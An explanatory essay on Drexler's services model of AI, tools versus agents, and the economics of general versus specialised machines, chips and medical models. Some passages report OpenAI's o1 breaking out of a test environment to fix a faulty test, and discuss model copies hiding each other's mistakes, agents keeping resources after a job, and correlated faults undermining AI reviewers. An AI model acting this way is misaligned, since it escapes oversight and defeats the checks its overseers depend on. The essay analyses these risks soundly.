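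A collection of services needs some way to send each task to the right one, which was the job of Bundy's Big Switch. Drexler suggests describing every task and every service by a list of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. One common measure of closeness, for lists scaled to length 1, is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. Suppose the first number stands for translation and the second for chemistry:

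- A translation service sits at (1, 0) and a chemistry service at (0, 1).
- A client asks for a translation of a chemistry patent, a task at (0.8, 0.6).
- The translation service scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and the chemistry service scores 0.6, so the translator gets the job.
- Somebody later builds a translator for technical documents at (0.6, 0.8). It scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and takes over such jobs.

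Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers and learn them from data. If no service scores well, the collection has a gap that the development services can try to fill. This switch is more flexible than the one Bundy described, but it picks only the closest specialist, and some jobs need the translator's and the chemist's knowledge at once.

### Tasks that do not divide

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo accepts that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. For instance, a program might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as they do. But he doubts that services could match a unified agent at the hardest work.

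His example is the essay he was writing. Throughout, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of the theory, which came from conversations and reading, drew on broad background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding on to one that writes essays.

The partial answer in Drexler's report is that much specialised knowledge comes in blocks that have little to do with one another. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, and whoever coordinates them needs only a little of what each one knows. A single system that did all their work would need the same divisions inside it, though they would be hidden. He cites a 2017 translation model whose thousands of expert subnetworks came to specialise in different features of language without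 anyone assigning those specialities.

Ngo doesn't deny that a general machine may have parts, but he objects to requiring people to specify what each part does and understand how the parts communicate, because engineers were already getting better results by letting training determine both. The 2017 translation model supports Ngo's view as much as Drexler's, since nobody assigned its experts their roles and none of them was a service that a client could buy. The language models of 2026 also support Ngo's view, since one model can read a report, follow the argument and draft a reply without anyone having to decide where understanding stops and writing begins.

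Ngo also points out that people use largely the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, combining them in one system may be more efficient, especially if that system picks up new tasks quickly without retraining.

Long projects raise a further difficulty. If a government uses a collection of services to build a vaccine factory over four years, some system has to choose the services, monitor their progress and change the plan when a supplier fails. This overseer needs broad knowledge of the world and has to work over a long period, so it looks much more like a general agent than a translation service does. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into limited services as well. The disagreement would then be about how well the divided overseer competes with an undivided one, which only experiments can settle.

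Drexler expects people to hand decisions that reward speed to machines, as in missile defence and share trading, but to stay in charge of long-range ones. A strategy takes months or years to draw up, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person several excellent options. But choosing among them keeps that person in control only if she can tell which are good. Ngo replies to Drexler that a chief executive who can't improve on the system's advice adds nothing, and that a company might remove her and give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

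### Tools that advise and agents that act

An older dispute concerned systems that only give advice. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his terms, a tool works out which action would score highest and explains the result to a person, while an agent works out the action and then takes it. He thought programmers could nearly always choose to build the tool.

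Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that the choice would not last, partly because a person who approves every step slows the system down. If checking takes up a share *h* of the original time and the software does the rest *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

When a design job takes 40 hours and checking takes one of them, the checker adds little to the total. But once software does the other 39 hours of work in one hour, checking takes half the time, and even infinitely fast software could then only double the speed.

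People who work with a program can also make its results worse. In "advanced chess", humans play with the help of programs, and at first the humans chose most of the moves. Gwern reports that from around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Customers also want the result itself. A driver who asks for directions, for example, would usually prefer to arrive without driving.

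This is a good argument against Karnofsky's proposal but a much weaker one against CAIS. Drexler's services include machines that act, such as self-driving cars, and he expects machines to take over decisions where speed matters. A driverless taxi can act on its own all day without needing to run the taxi company. Refuting Drexler would require showing that broad agents beat narrow ones, which doesn't depend on how quickly a human can check a machine's decisions.

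Gwern's other argument, that agency makes a system more intelligent, comes closer. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to look up. Directing its own learning lets an AI learn from less data, just as a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. An agent can also stop acting whenever action doesn't help, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to stop.

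Choosing training examples is a very limited action, and a system can do it without any aim beyond the training run. The evidence since then is mixed. Language models got most of their broad knowledge by predicting text people had already written, without acting on anything. But much of that text describes people pursuing goals, and Gwern took the risk more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. Companies later gave such models tools and trained them further to carry out tasks.

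*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it is the most effective resource its owner has. The owner can refuse such plans or rule them out in the request, but a competitor might accept one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on the danger from AI, says that laboratories are deliberately building agents because their users want them. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. This shows that a model can take steps nobody asked for while doing a job, but not that o1 had any goal that outlasted the job.

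### Cars, cranes and common sense

Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report for his blog Slate Star Codex, explained it with an analogy. A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built separate machines for those jobs. The car, the crane and the gun are each far better at their job than a body is. He thought the same might happen with minds.

The analogy works better for physical machines than for models. A car with a crane bolted to its roof would carry the extra weight on every trip. Teaching a translation model to play Go adds no physical weight, but the model may need to be larger, and a larger model takes more computing for every sentence it translates.

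One of Alexander's three remaining doubts concerned tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people rely on common sense gathered from thousands of other fields. Drexler agreed that such tasks may need systems that have a broad picture of the world and learn as they go, but he still called those systems services. That reply preserves the theory but makes it less informative, because if a system that can reason about almost anything counts as a service, the word describes how people use the system and leaves open how general it is.

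His second doubt was that agents might be easier to train than services. He imagined AIs that learn by surviving in simulated worlds and acquire something like drives in the process. Developers instead trained language models on text first, and only later to act. Like Gwern, he also wondered how long a system could keep improving without choosing for itself what to read and whom to consult. He expected eventual pressure to build agents because services limited in this way would be less effective. Drexler's answer is that a collection of services could do the same work, but that depends on whether the work can be divided, as Ngo asked.

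### Foundation models and common ancestors

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum post, argues that Drexler's report missed the most important development of the following years. Companies train one foundation model and fine-tune it for many tasks, so the tasks share most of the training cost. Many readers of the report had pictured developers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, beginning with the cheapest, though the post grants that Drexler may not have meant this. Training from scratch made sense when training was cheap, but it is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes something like 10^25 arithmetic operations.

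It follows that most important AIs will be modified versions of a few base models. A translation service, a legal assistant and a robot's controller may have different makers and names but be built on the same one. The products would then be as varied as Drexler expected, even though their underlying models had converged. A fault in a base model can also appear in every product built on it.

One safeguard in his model is to have independent systems check each other's work, and shared faults weaken it. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they are copies that fail on the same cases, both miss it in 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Fine-tuning and different instructions can make copies less alike, but how often both miss an error depends on how much their mistakes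 still overlap, and counting the reviewers doesn't measure that overlap.

According to the 2023 post, specialists will return at a later stage because a general model costs more to run. Once a company has adapted a model to one task, it will want to make the model as small as the task allows. One common method is distillation, in which engineers train a small model to reproduce a large one's answers. A translation model could probably be made much smaller, while a system that did a chief executive's job might need the general model's full range of abilities. Many products would then begin as general models but be specialised by the time customers used them.

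Drexler had expected broad ability to come from combining components. In 2019 he saw little reason to train a single undivided system on tasks as different as witty conversation and driving. In 2023 he wrote that his abstract model had fitted events quite well, although the technology had diverged from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined that specialised services would run on specialised systems, but a single technology, the language model, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because a broad model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

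He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He had argued that a general agent would have to combine an enormous range of separate functions in one system, and he thought language models weakened that argument significantly but not decisively. He still knew of no persuasive case that a unified agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable team of task-focused ones. Yet he expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models, until they could do whatever a well-behaved general agent could. To a customer who sees only the results, such a service would be a general agent, and the reason to call it a collection would be how it works internally.

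### The model in 2026

Several of Drexler's expectations match AI in 2026 well. AI companies sell access to their models as a service and mostly release fixed versions, which don't keep learning while in use. Many copies run at once, each on a different client's job. Some products, like Hexagon's robots, are teams. In some coding products, one copy of a model divides a job and gives the pieces to others. However, the members of a coding team are often the same model with different instructions, so they divide the work without differing much in training.

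His expectation that breadth would come from joining narrow components has proved the least accurate. He found it hard to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 now generalises across fields as different as software and robot control, though separately trained specialists such as AlphaFold remain. AI companies use AI to develop AI, as he predicted, but they give much of that work to the general models they sell.

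It is less clear whether a million copies of one model are a million AIs or one, and commenters on the 2023 post disagreed about this at length. One argued that copies of GPT-4 were close to a single entity because they shared the same values and memories and had no rival factions. The post's author replied that instructions can change a copy's values and that the copies didn't work together towards any long-term goal. The commenter also noted that people who believed in a single dangerous agent had always expected it to copy itself, so the number of copies supports neither side. The number of companies also supports neither side, since, according to another commenter, Drexler could easily imagine his whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

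A more informative test would be to replace one part of a system with a rival company's version. If the rest works about as well as before, the parts are separate services with clear boundaries. If performance collapses, the parts depended on something they had learned together.

A tester could also have two copies of a model bargain over a price, one for the buyer and one for the seller, then repeat the trial with models from different companies. If the copies bargain as hard as the unrelated models, their aims come mainly from their clients. If they bargain less hard, or hide each other's mistakes when asked to check for them, they are acting more like one agent. The tester would need many trials, since two copies may settle quickly only because they reason alike.

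What a system keeps after a job ends is also evidence of whether it is a service or an agent. A translation service stops when the translation is done, but an agent with a lasting goal would have reasons to keep notes, computing power or access to accounts for later. Drexler himself saw no sharp line between the safe services and the dangerous agents, and a system could move gradually from one to the other. If a company gave all its copies of a model one permanent memory and let them set their own tasks from it, the collection would become much more like a single agent, even without retraining.

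## When a general machine is cheaper than a specialised one

A company with ten jobs to automate can buy ten specialised machines or one general one. If both options do acceptable work, it will usually choose the cheaper one. A short formula shows what determines which is cheaper.

### The cost of building

Suppose there are *n* tasks. A specialist for one task costs *c* to build, so specialists for all of them cost *nc*. A generalist costs *G* to build and another *a* to adapt to each task, or *G + na* altogether. The generalist is cheaper when

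n > G / (c − a)

This holds only if adapting the generalist costs less than building a specialist from scratch. Otherwise the generalist never pays.

If a specialised machine costs $1 trillion, a general one costs $999 billion and adapting the general one to each task costs $1 billion, both routes cost $1 trillion for a single task. For two tasks, the general machine costs $1.001 trillion in total and the specialised machines cost $2 trillion. For ten, the totals are $1.009 trillion and $10 trillion. Once the general machine exists, a task has to be worth only $1 billion to somebody to justify automating it, rather than $1 trillion, so a great many tasks could become worth automating at about the same time.

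The result is lopsided because the example assumes that general ability costs no more than one specialist. If a specialist costs only $10 billion and nothing else changes, the generalist needs 999/9 = 111 tasks to break even. If adaptation also costs $9 billion instead of $1 billion, the generalist needs 999 tasks. The break-even point depends as much on the gap between *c* and *a* as on the size of *G*.

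The comparison also depends on who pays *G*. A start-up that rents an existing foundation model compares *c* with *a* plus the rent, which is why many products are now built on a few base models.

### The cost of running

A general model usually costs more to run than a specialist. Let *g* be the cost of one run on the generalist and *s* the cost on the specialist. Over *v* runs, the specialist costs *c + vs* and the adapted generalist *a + vg*. If *s* is lower than *g*, the specialist is cheaper when

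v > (c − a) / (g − s)

Suppose a parcel company wants software that spots damaged boxes in photographs. A specialised model costs $500,000 to build and 0.1 cents per photograph to run. Adapting a general model costs $20,000, and each photograph then costs 1 cent. The specialised model costs $480,000 more up front but saves 0.9 cents per photograph, so it takes about 53 million photographs to recover the difference. That would take 53 years for a regional carrier with a million parcels a year, but about three months for a national one with 200 million.

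Even a small saving per run will repay the cost of a specialised machine if the machine runs enough times and its task stays the same. But a carrier that changes its cameras every year may have to retrain its specialised machine every year too.

A generalist can therefore lose its busiest tasks one by one, which weakens the case for building one to do the rest. Say the general model cost $10 million to develop, with the same costs per task as before. It then needs 21 tasks to break even on building costs, so it is easily worth building for 100. But if the 85 busiest tasks move to specialists, the remaining 15 would cost $10.3 million with a generalist and $7.5 million with specialists. The existing generalist keeps those 15 tasks because its $10 million is already spent, but developing a successor just for them would not be worthwhile.

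### Many small markets or one large one

The spread of buyers across tasks matters as well as their number. *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market* (Bresnahan and Gambardella, 1998) distinguishes broad demand, in which buyers are spread over many markets, from deep demand, in which most buyers are in one or a few markets. Broad demand favours general tools and deep demand favours dedicated ones. *Specializing in general purpose technologies as a firm long-term strategy* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) gives the example of 100 firms in 10 markets. Demand is broad if each market has 10 firms, and deep if one market has 91 firms and the other nine have one each.

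In that example, suppose adapting a tool to a market costs the seller $1 million, and each firm that buys it brings in $200,000. If every market has 10 firms, each adaptation brings in $2 million and all ten are worthwhile. If one market has 91 firms and the other nine have one each, the large market brings in $18.2 million, but each small one brings in $200,000, a fifth of the cost of adapting the tool. The seller would then do better to design the tool only for the large market.

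Conti and his co-authors tested the idea on American laser makers between 1993 and 2001. A laser maker can sell a general laser to manufacturers in many industries or a dedicated laser to a few, and it can also build finished products. The researchers found that making general lasers for others could be a lasting strategy for established firms, especially where buyers were evenly spread and the firm had invested heavily in research. The evidence covers sellers' choices, so it doesn't show which lasers were cheaper for buyers. It does suggest that one general robot could suit thousands of different workshops, while a large parcel company with hundreds of identical sorting halls might order a dedicated machine.

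### Machines that stand idle

A robot costs money even when it is idle, which is much less of a problem for software. *Arch2030*, a report on the future of computer design (Ceze, Hill and Wenisch, 2016), describes how cloud companies share hardware among customers who each need a fraction of it at varying times. Sharing lets them charge far less than each customer would pay for its own hardware. When demand rises, a company can start another copy of a model, but it would have to buy another robot.

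Suppose a hotel has five jobs for machines: cleaning floors for three hours at night, moving linen for two hours in the morning, restocking rooms for two in the afternoon, taking out rubbish for two in the evening and carrying luggage for one. Five specialised machines cost $10 a day each, or $50 in total. A general robot costs $30 a day and works at the same speed. The jobs take ten hours in total and happen at different times, so one robot can do them all and save the hotel $20 a day.

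If guests check out while the robot is moving linen, the hotel needs a second robot, and two robots cost $60. A slow robot can also eliminate the saving. If it takes three times as long as the specialised machines, ten hours of work becomes thirty, more than one robot can do in a day.

A dishwasher makes sense when the same task recurs often. In a restaurant, a robot that washed plates would spend its whole shift on them, and the owner would be paying for abilities that nobody used. At home the answer is less obvious than Mason's kitchen suggests. A robot that costs $30 for ten working hours costs $3 an hour, so 40 minutes of washing up takes $2 of its time. A $730 dishwasher that lasts ten years costs 20 cents a day, plus water and power. The family should keep the dishwasher if the robot has other work to do. If the robot would otherwise be idle, its time is nearly free, and the dishwasher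 is worth having only if it washes better.

Households once faced a similar choice with electric motors. According to Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2018), a sewing machine with a built-in electric motor cost $35 in 1917, or 28% of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton-Beach sold a separate "home motor" for $11.50 that could power several hand-driven appliances. People rarely needed it for two tasks at once, such as sewing and mixing cake batter. Even so, each appliance now has its own motor, from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 watts in a blender.

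Thompson and Spanuth blame slow progress in motors. If motors had improved quickly enough, one design could have been powerful enough for a blender and as cheap as a small fan's motor. Instead, powerful motors stayed expensive. There may also be a simpler reason. Sharing one motor between appliances saves the price of the extra motors, and as that price fell relative to incomes, fewer people would bother to move a motor from one appliance to another. The same could happen with robots if specialised ones become cheap.

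Tractors, by contrast, first spread quickly for a few narrow uses, and reached nearly all crops and field operations only after their design became more general, according to *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* (Gross, 2018). A machine's specialised start is therefore poor evidence that it will stay specialised.

### How general computers won

Computers are the best-documented case, because they have moved in both directions between specialised and general machines. Early machines had one use each. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how available hardware decides which research ideas succeed, gives the example of the Jacquard loom. Its owner could thread it for a new pattern, but this was so expensive that most owners threaded it only once. The ENIAC computer of 1946 was universal in theory but mostly calculated artillery tables, because even a slightly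 different calculation meant rewiring it by hand.

In the formula, *a* was too high. Computers that stored their instructions in memory lowered it, because changing the task now meant changing the program. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for chips for a calculator. Intel built a universal processor, the 4004, instead of a chip that could only run that calculator. It finished the 4004 in 1971 and could sell it to anyone willing to write software.

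Sales then paid for better chips, which attracted new buyers. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processors became about 400,000 times faster after 1971. A specialised chip stayed the same once it was made, but it had to compete with every universal chip released during its lifetime.

Their model puts numbers on this race. A buyer can have one specialised chip or, for the same money, a series of universal chips, each better than the last. Let *T* be the number of years for which the price of the specialised chip would keep the buyer in universal ones. The two choices tie when

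Pₛ / Pᵤ = (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

*Pₛ* is the speed of the specialised chip and *Pᵤ* the speed of the first universal chip. The rate *r* is ln(1 + λ), where λ is the yearly improvement of universal chips. The right-hand side is the average speed of universal chips over the *T* years, divided by *Pᵤ*.

1. A universal chip costs about $100 to supply. Half is the cost of making it and half its share of fixed costs such as design. The buyer replaces it every four years.
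2. A specialised chip also costs $50 to make, but its buyers must share about $30 million in fixed costs.
3. If they order 167,000 chips, each carries $180 of that, for a total of $230. This would buy 2.3 universal chips, enough for 9.2 years.
4. Between 2000 and 2004, universal chips gained 48% a year in performance per dollar. At that rate, their average speed over 9.2 years is about ten times that of the first chip.
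5. A specialised chip that starts out ten times faster therefore only ties.

By 2008 to 2013, the yearly gain had fallen to 8%. Over the same 9.2 years, universal chips would then average only 1.5 times their starting speed, so a special chip with a tenfold advantage would win easily. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips buyers must order before specialising pays:

| Speed advantage of the special chip | Chips needed when universal chips gain 48% a year | Chips needed when they gain 8% a year |
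|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

These volumes shouldn't be taken too literally. With an order of 27,000, each specialised chip costs about $1,160, as much as 46 years' worth of universal chips, and the model unrealistically assumes the buyer uses it for that long. The model is more convincing about the direction of the change, and about why slower improvement in universal chips makes some specialised chips worthwhile that weren't before.

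It also leaves out software at first. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting a program for a new chip at $11 a line, or about $500 million for Microsoft Office. In their formula, the number of chips needed rises in proportion to fixed costs, so adding $500 million to the original $30 million would lift the tenfold case from 27,000 chips to nearly 480,000. A company that has paid to move its software to a specialised chip will also be slow to move back.

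### How chips specialised again

As progress slowed, the cycle that had favoured universal chips began to reverse. Some users switched to specialised chips, leaving fewer to pay for the next universal chip, so universal chips improved even more slowly. Meanwhile, a new factory for the most advanced chips cost around $7 billion. The number of companies making such chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by the mid-2010s.

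The best-known beneficiary was the graphics processing unit (GPU), which makers developed for video games and film animation. In Thompson and Spanuth's comparison, one GPU does 3,584 calculations at once and an ordinary processor does 28, though each calculation takes longer on the GPU. Neural networks mostly do simple calculations that can run at the same time, so researchers began running them on GPUs. Hooker describes a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

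In 2013 Google worked out that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres. It designed a chip that could run only neural networks, at a fixed cost that experts put at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a gain equal to seven years of ordinary chip progress. Few companies had that much demand for a single task. Ceze and colleagues observed in 2016 that specialised chips had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games.

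The 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* describes who gets left behind as computing moves to specialised chips. Databases are an important case because their calculations gain little from specialised hardware. A scientist with a rare calculation needs too few chips to justify a custom design. Thousands of small users might together have enough demand but can't easily organise a joint order. A cloud company can combine their demand by paying for the chip and renting it out to them, so being small is less of an obstacle than it used to be.

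AI models became more general even as the hardware they ran on became more specialised. Google's chip runs only neural networks, but a neural network can translate, play Go or move a robot arm. Specialised chips also made computing cheaper, which helped make these general models affordable. But the chips put people with unusual ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker notes that capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's chips.

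General AI models are now in much the same position as universal chips in the 1990s. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's success rate on a simulated two-arm robot. A company that had spent a year building a specialised system to beat the older model could have been overtaken before it sold anything. If general models start improving more slowly, the same system might stay ahead for years. Specialised systems may therefore gain ground even if nobody finds a better way to build them.

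### When AI builds the specialists

So far *c* has been large. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) show that it has fallen sharply for some software. They had an AI agent write a new program for each narrow class of inputs, in a field where a few general programs usually serve everyone.

A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and looks for values that make the whole formula true. For "(A or B) and not A", A must be false and B true. Engineers use these solvers to check circuits, verify software and find compatible versions of programs. General solvers contain sixty years of tricks, so until recently hardly anyone would have written a solver for a single application.

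Green and colleagues say that a task suits this treatment if its inputs vary enough for specialising to help, its performance can be measured, and somebody can check the results with little effort, because nobody should trust the program's author. SAT meets all three conditions. A checker can put proposed values back into the formula, and when a solver reports that no values work, it must supply a proof for the checker to verify.

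The experiment used 31,809 formulas from 189 families, each sharing a common origin. For every family, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol received 80% of the formulas for training and wrote solvers for them. It had up to two hours of working time and ten rounds of testing. The final test used the other 20% to compare each specialised solver with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas.

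Each specialist took about an hour and a half and $37 to produce. The specialists did better than the general solvers on 121 of the 189 families. Across all families, they scored 12 times better on average, or 5 times better when checking time was included. The average is a geometric mean, which keeps a few huge gains from dominating, and the score combines speed with a penalty for unsolved formulas. Some of the largest gains came from recognising what a formula described. For example, the solver for a family about placing rooks on a chessboard could show that a formula required more rooks than the rows could hold, without searching through combinations.

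The same narrowness caused the failures. One family consisted of a single formula with its variables renamed and its parts reordered, and it happened to fall in the test set. The agent had never seen anything like it, and its solver did about 10,000 times worse on that family than the general one. On another family, the specialist was 917 times better than the general solver, but it was worse when proof checking was included, because its proofs took little computation to produce and a lot to check.

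The volume formula works here with time instead of money. If a general solver needs 10 seconds per formula and a specialist needs 2, the specialist makes up the hour and a half spent building it after 5,400/8 = 675 formulas. In simulations with realistic mixtures of formulas and machines, Green and colleagues found that some form of specialising was the best policy for most families of more than 2,000 formulas. For smaller families, running an existing solver was often quicker.

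Results in working software were less impressive, showing that a large gain in one component may not carry over to the whole system. The researchers took formulas from five real systems, built specialists for them and measured performance on the whole job with new inputs. The specialists won in two systems, both of which check circuits. In the others, they lost time writing proofs that the existing software didn't need, or competed with tools that already used a faster method than SAT.

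The study supports specialists less clearly than its title suggests. A general model wrote every specialist, and *c* was only $37 because OpenAI had already paid *G*. The researchers also combined more than a hundred prototype specialists into one general solver, which won the SAT track of the field's 2026 competition. This kind of convergence works for SAT because a whole formula can go to one specialist, whereas Ngo's essay needed several kinds of understanding at once.

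Robots don't meet the conditions nearly as well. The SAT experiment ran solvers more than 1.8 million times, and each wrong answer wasted only a little computing time. A laundry robot would take far too long to fold 1.8 million real shirts, and a surgical robot can't learn by making mistakes on patients. Simulation helps only to the extent that simulated shirts behave like real ones.

### Small models inside agents

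Since 2025, some researchers have made a related argument for using small language models in software agents. An agent may call a language model dozens of times to finish one job, and most of those calls are for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as finding the date in an email, filling in a field, or choosing between two tools. A small model trained on records of such calls could handle them, and the agent would use a large general model only for the difficult ones.

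Suppose an agent that books trips makes 50 calls per booking, 40 of them routine. A call costs 1 cent on the large model and 0.05 cents on the small one. Using the large model for every call costs 50 cents per booking, while using the small model for the routine calls reduces that to 12 cents. If preparing the small model costs $5,000, it pays for itself after about 13,000 bookings.

Mistakes can cancel this saving. If the small model makes one extra mistake in every 100 routine calls, it makes 0.4 extra mistakes per booking. If each costs a dollar to fix, that adds 40 cents per booking, which is more than the 38 cents saved. The case for small models is therefore strongest where the software can catch an error immediately, such as a date that isn't in the calendar.

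### What nobody knows about robots

For robots, most of the numbers in these formulas are unknown, including *G*. As a rough guess, recording Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience at Maniformer's $12 an hour would cost about $10.5 billion. But nobody has shown that a general robot model needs that much data or that it would be enough. Video and simulation might replace most of the recorded data.

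The cost of adapting such a model to a new task is just as uncertain, and the number of tasks needed to break even depends heavily on it. Suppose *G* is $10.5 billion and a specialised robot system costs $20 million to develop. If each adaptation costs $1 million, the general model breaks even at about 553 tasks. If each costs $15 million, because every site needs its own grippers, safety tests and months of corrections, it breaks even at 2,100.

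Running costs depend on the speed and price of real robots, which companies have begun to measure, and on how often robots fail, which they publish less readily. A failure that wastes a second in a warehouse may lead to a lawsuit in a hospital, so *g* varies with the setting even for a single machine. Idle time depends on when jobs fall during the day. A household whose chores all come at six in the evening gets much less from a shared robot than one whose chores are spread out. The rate at which general robots will improve is also unknown. In the chip model, lowering the rate of improvement from 48% to 8%, with nothing else changed, cut the order needed for a tenfold advantage to about a sixth.

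## Tests of general and specialised models in medicine

Medical language models are much easier to compare than robots, because researchers can give a general model and a specialised one the same thousand questions in an afternoon. But two studies from the summer of 2026 reached opposite conclusions about which kind gives doctors better answers. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers set them up.

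### What makes a comparison fair

A hospital choosing a product wants to know whether the best specialised model beats the best general one. To find out whether medical training improves a model, a developer should instead compare the specialised model with the base model it was built on. A specialised model built on a two-year-old base may lose to this year's general model only because its base is older.

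In both comparisons, researchers need to give the models the same questions and put equal effort into their prompts. A prompt is the text that a model receives, including any instructions and worked examples. A prompt that suits one model can work poorly for another, so researchers should find the best prompt for each model, using questions left out of the final test.

The test questions should also be new to the models. General models train on much of the public internet, which may include old exams and their answers. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) lists such leaks among the main problems in the field. Another is that AI models, which often grade long answers because doctors are expensive, tend to give their own answers higher marks.

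### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

In 2023 a Google team fine-tuned the company's general model PaLM 2 for medicine and called the result Med-PaLM 2. The training data consisted of 193,000 multiple-choice exam questions and 64 questions that needed long answers, though those 64 made up a quarter of the training mixture. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) reported a record score of 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. That score came from a version tuned only for exam questions. The main version scored 85.4%.

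Part of that score came from prompting. For each question, the main version wrote 11 answers with its reasoning, then used all 11 to write 33 revised answers, which took 44 calls to the model in total. Its final answer was the most common of the 33. With one call and five worked examples, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%. In the same format, OpenAI's general model GPT-4 scored 81.4%, and an unreleased version that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave as an assistant scored 86.1%.

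Google's lead over that unreleased version was therefore 0.4 points, or about five questions. The margin of error for a score of 86% on 1,273 questions is

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,273) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points either way, so a lead of five questions means very little.

Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, showed how far prompting alone could take GPT-4. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

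1. Software finds the five most similar questions in the exam's training set, by comparing lists of numbers, as in Drexler's scheme for matching tasks to services.
2. The prompt includes those five questions with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. The researchers had discarded every explanation that led to a wrong answer.
3. GPT-4 reasons step by step and answers the new question. It does this five times, with the choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

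GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt. Its error rate of 9.8% was 27% lower than Med-PaLM 2's 13.5%, and it used five calls per question instead of 44. To check that they had not fitted the method to the test, the researchers hid a fifth of the questions in each of nine medical datasets until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others. It also scored higher when given its own explanations as examples (86.9%) than when given those that doctors had written for Google (83.8%). Nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine, and it raised scores by about as much in fields such as law, accounting and nursing.

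This was strong evidence against the view that only a specially trained model could achieve top results in medicine. It didn't show that medical training is useless, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models and the researchers did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt also used medical exam questions with known answers, much as Google's training had, but GPT-4 looked them up as needed instead of being trained on them. GPT-4's lead varied from test to test, and on 500 questions about biomedical research it was a single question. Both teams had an interest in the outcome, since Singhal's worked at Google and Nori's at Microsoft and OpenAI.

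A year later, the special prompting was hardly necessary. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, on MedQA. It scored 96.0% with a plain prompt, and adding five worked examples lowered its score. The model also scored 98.2% on 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 medical licensing exam, which was held after its training data ended, so it had not just memorised old exams. But a model that scores 96% on MedQA misses only about 51 questions, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

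### Does medical training help?

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared each of seven medical language models with the public general model that its makers had trained further on medical text. The contest between Google and Microsoft had not included this comparison. They chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a difference as a win only if it was unlikely to be due to chance. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

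*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version, covered ten medical language models and added questions about real clinical notes, which are full of jargon and bad grammar. On those questions, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons with their base models and lost 56.7%. Training both models in each pair further on the task itself helped the medical models a little. They then beat their base models by an average of 1.6 points on questions of medical knowledge, but still did not beat them on clinical notes.

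The way the makers of these models tested them helps explain the large gains they reported. Of the nine original papers that the researchers checked, only six compared the medical model with its base, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance. The choice of prompt mattered too. When Jeong and his co-authors used one fixed prompt for every model and skipped the statistical test, medical training looked much better than it was. *Med42-v2* (2024) reports that its larger models beat GPT-4 on every dataset. But their makers had trained them on questions from the same exam collections, so Jeong's team left them out of its results on medical knowledge.

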